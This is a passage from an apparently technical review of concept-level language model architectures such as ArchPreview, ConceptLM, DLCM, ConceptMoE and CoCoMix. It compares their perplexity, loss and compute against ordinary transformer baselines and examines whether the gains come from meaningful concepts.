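The team ran a better-controlled comparison on the first 200 billion tokens, using the same training recipe for every model. A concept layer has as many parameters as an ordinary layer but runs only once for every four tokens, so eight concept layers use about as much computation as two ordinary ones. Parameters and computation in this table are in units of one ordinary layer.

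| Model | Parameters | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 32 | 32 |
| OLMo with two more layers | 34 | 34 |
| ArchPreview | 40 | 34 |
| OLMo with eight more layers | 40 | 40 |

ArchPreview had a clearly lower loss than OLMo with two extra layers, which used the same amount of computation. It came close to matching OLMo with eight extra layers while using 85% of that model's computation. At this scale, then, concept layers can replace ordinary layers and use less computation, but they don't perform better. This is a practical advantage, but the module could provide it without having learned anything conceptual.

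The same experiment added ArchPreview's parts one at a time. The module lowered the loss, extra residual links lowered it further, and the concept loss lowered it slightly more. The links let each layer draw directly on the results of earlier layers, in proportions that depend on the current vector. Most of this could be added to any transformer. In a version with about a billion parameters, the links lowered the loss by 0.0323 and increased computation by only 0.051%.

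The ordinary models in the 200-billion-token comparison had no such links, which made ArchPreview look better. In a separate test, the team gave both kinds of model the links. OLMo-3-3B averaged a loss of 2.3805 over 150 billion tokens, while an ArchPreview of similar size averaged 2.3707 with 0.57% less computation. The difference of 0.0098 amounts to about 1% in perplexity. Because these figures are averages over the whole run, the gap may have been wider by the end. This ArchPreview also had 19 layers to OLMo's 16, so some of the gain may come from the additional parameters.

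The team also estimates that OLMo-3 needs 1.74 times as much computation as ArchPreview to reach the same loss when both have the best balance of size and data. The largest model used for this estimate took 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of what the full ArchPreview took, so the estimate may not hold at full scale.

ConceptLM gives a different picture of equal-sized models. Liu and colleagues added either ordinary layers or concept layers to a model with 160 million parameters and measured its perplexity on web text:

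| Layers added | Ordinary layers | Concept layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.77 | 12.64 |
| 6 | 12.74 | 12.45 |
| 10 | 12.73 | 12.32 |

Here the concept layers did better with the same number of parameters and less computation. But the ordinary layers were a weak baseline, because increasing their number from two to ten hardly helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model was too narrow to benefit from so much depth. A wider ordinary model would have been a fairer comparison, and Tack and colleagues widened theirs. In the larger comparison with ArchPreview, the additional ordinary layers did help, and the concept layers' advantage at equal size disappeared.

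Concept layers also save training time. When Liu and colleagues added two of them to Llama-3.1-8B and continued its training, the run took 71 hours, compared with 80 for two ordinary layers. The model with concept layers averaged 47.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 47.2 for the one with ordinary layers. But Llama scored 47.5 after the same training with no new layers.

### Spans of varying length

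A fixed span gives every four tokens the same share of the module's computation, even when some are easy to predict, such as "America" after "the United States of". *Dynamic Large Concept Models* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model, DLCM, that learns from its own vectors where each span should end. A concept in this model is a span of varying length, averaging four tokens in the main setting. The aim is to merge predictable tokens into longer spans and use the saved computation on harder passages.

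Qu and colleagues report a 2.69% average improvement on 12 benchmarks with equal inference compute. The conference version of *Dynamic Large Concept Models* (DLCM) reports the same improvement with about 34% less computation. These are different claims, because a model that uses the freed computation for a larger concept module no longer reduces total computation. When computation is equal, DLCM has the same confound as ArchPreview, because it moves about a third of its computation into a higher-capacity module.

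*ConceptMoE* (2026) controls for this better. It uses a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks, so researchers can set the total number of parameters and the computation separately. The concept part of the model has vectors 4/3 as long as those in the rest, so each step there takes (4/3)² = 16/9 times as much computation. Spans average 16/9 tokens, so there are fewer steps, which offsets the extra computation. With the same total parameters and computation per token, ConceptMoE did better than the ordinary model on most measures, at both 12 and 24 billion parameters.

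So a larger parameter count can't be the whole explanation. The researchers credit the learned spans, which let the model use more computation on complex passages. But the concept part also has longer vectors, which could help by themselves. Comparing learned spans with fixed spans of the same average length, with everything else equal, would isolate the effect of the boundaries. If the learned spans worked better, that would show that the model allocates computation well, but not necessarily that each span corresponds to an idea.

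*One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (2026), a later paper in this line of work, trains a single model to work with several compression ratios so that users can choose how much computation to use.

### The effect of a harder task

If the benefit comes from having to predict concepts, it should disappear without the concept loss. Liu and colleagues tested this on a model with 160 million parameters and 30 billion training tokens:

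| Model and training losses | Perplexity on web text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with two more layers, token loss | 12.77 | 40.1% |
| Concept module, token loss only | 12.64 | 39.6% |
| Concept module, token and concept losses | 13.21 | 39.5% |
| Concept module, all three losses | 12.64 | 40.3% |
| Ordinary model, predicting four tokens at a time | 14.83 | 38.4% |

The module lowered perplexity just as much when the model was trained without the concept loss. Adding the concept and codebook losses together raised accuracy by 0.7 points, but some of this gain came from WinoGrande, a test where both versions scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Using the concept loss without the codebook loss made perplexity worse, perhaps because the codebook entries no longer followed the vectors they were meant to describe.

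A harder task isn't enough by itself either, since the model that predicted four tokens at a time did worst. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work found no benefit from this method in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

ContextLM, an earlier model by Dai and colleagues, provides another comparison. It has a similar module but no explicit concept target, so next-token prediction alone determines what the module learns. These are the average perplexities of the GPT-2 versions on four sets of text:

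| Size of the original model | Original | With two more layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 101.94 | 99.14 | 87.19 | 84.75 |
| 355 million | 52.57 | 52.55 | 43.06 | 40.51 |
| 774 million | 36.35 | 32.89 | 31.80 | 29.61 |
| 1.5 billion | 29.68 | 30.01 | 25.93 | 26.38 |

At the largest size, ContextLM, which has no concept target, had slightly better average perplexity than ConceptLM. The difference comes entirely from one version of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. ConceptLM did better on the other three sets, but LAMBADA's perplexities are so high that they dominate the averages.

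On the web text alone, ConceptLM beat ContextLM at every size, but ContextLM achieved 63% to 82% of ConceptLM's improvement over the ordinary model with two more layers. So most of the gain doesn't depend on an explicit concept target. ContextLM's share was smallest in the largest model, so the target may matter more as models grow, but four sizes are too few to establish a trend. ArchPreview's small gain from the concept loss also suggests that the harder task helps somewhat.

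The Intern-NCP Team compared the concept module with a layer that predicts the token two positions ahead. Adding this layer to OLMo-3-3B with residual links lowered its loss by 0.0065 and raised training computation by about 16%. Adding it to ArchPreview, which already predicted a summary of the next four tokens, still lowered the loss by 0.0043.

### Do better concepts explain any of the gain?

If the quality of the concepts mattered, cruder concepts should make a model perform worse. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of entries per codebook from 8 to 256, accuracy stayed between 40.0% and 40.4%, and perplexity on web text stayed between 12.62 and 12.70. They also moved the module to different depths. Perplexity was 12.52 when the module averaged vectors from before the first layer, and 12.64 when it averaged vectors from three quarters of the way through, which should contain much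 more context. Average perplexity across all four text sets was lower at the deeper position (55.04 compared with 63.25), though again mainly because of LAMBADA. These were small models, but the results suggest that the module's benefit depends little on how much meaning its concepts contain.

The best evidence that the content of concepts matters comes from CoCoMix, a model by Tack and colleagues. Its concepts are features that a sparse autoencoder found in GPT-2, so each represents something GPT-2 had already learned. For every token in the training text, the researchers pick the features that most affect GPT-2's prediction of the next token. CoCoMix learns to predict these features from its own vector for the token partway through the network. It then compresses its predictions into one vector, which it inserts into the sequence after the token so that later layers can attend to it.

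Tack and colleagues compared CoCoMix with ordinary training and with distillation, in which the new model also learns to imitate GPT-2's token probabilities. They trained every model on 20 billion tokens. Each cell gives perplexity on web text, then average accuracy.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 25.3; 42.7% | 25.2; 42.8% | 24.7; 42.9% |
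| 386 million | 16.3; 46.8% | 16.4; 47.0% | 15.9; 47.5% |
| 1.38 billion | 14.3; 48.7% | 14.2; 49.1% | 13.9; 49.7% |

The GPT-2 model that supplied the concepts has only 124 million parameters, but it helped models three and eleven times its size. In a longer run with 200 billion tokens, the largest CoCoMix model matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer tokens. The compared models had the same number of parameters, but CoCoMix used more computation per token because it inserts a vector after every token, which doubles the sequence length in the remaining layers. Using 21.5% fewer tokens reduces total computation only if each token takes less than about 27% more computation to process.

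Two further tests, on the smallest model, address this problem. In one, the researchers inserted "pause tokens", which give the model similar extra computation but carry no information about the text. CoCoMix did better, so the content of the inserted vectors matters. In the other, the model had to predict GPT-2's whole vector instead of selected features, and performance fell. Tack and colleagues think this is because the autoencoder separates meaningful concepts from noise. But the two versions also used different losses, since predicting a whole vector is regression and choosing features is closer to choosing tokens. A better control would use an autoencoder with random, frozen directions, which did nearly as well as a trained one in other tests.

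CoCoMix also weakens the argument it started from, because its concepts come from an ordinary model that learned them as a by-product of next-token prediction. Those concepts were already good enough to help train other models. CoCoMix adds a way to give them to a new model early in training.

ArchPreview does use its concept pathway. After the first stage, the Intern-NCP Team trained only the codebooks and the layers that predict their entries, 17 million parameters in all, on material from one subject. It compared this with training the whole model and with LoRA, a standard method that trains small added matrices, here also with 17 million parameters. These are the changes in points on tests of the same subject:

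| Subject | Concept pathway | LoRA | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +2.65 | +1.34 | −1.61 |
| Mathematics | +4.27 | +3.15 | +6.16 |
| Factual questions | +9.19 | +17.48 | +18.00 |

Changing the pathway changed what the model could do, so the pathway's contents affect the output. These changes helped less with learning facts. The team suggests that the model stores facts mainly in its ordinary feed-forward networks, which stayed fixed.

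The concept vectors also contain information about upcoming tokens. The team gave them to a small model that drafts several tokens at a time for ArchPreview to check. The average number of tokens ArchPreview accepted per round, including its own corrections, rose from 5.93 to 6.18, even though the small model already had five of ArchPreview's other vectors.

These vectors are useful for prediction, but that doesn't make them conceptual. Liu and colleagues and the Intern-NCP Team measured how well their models predict text and answer questions, but not whether spans with the same meaning get similar vectors. The team has released ArchPreview's weights, so other researchers could check whether "the bank approved it" and its French translation produce similar concepts, and compare the result with that for the encoder's ordinary vectors. They could also patch the predicted concept from one text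 into another and see whether the model continues with the same idea in different words.
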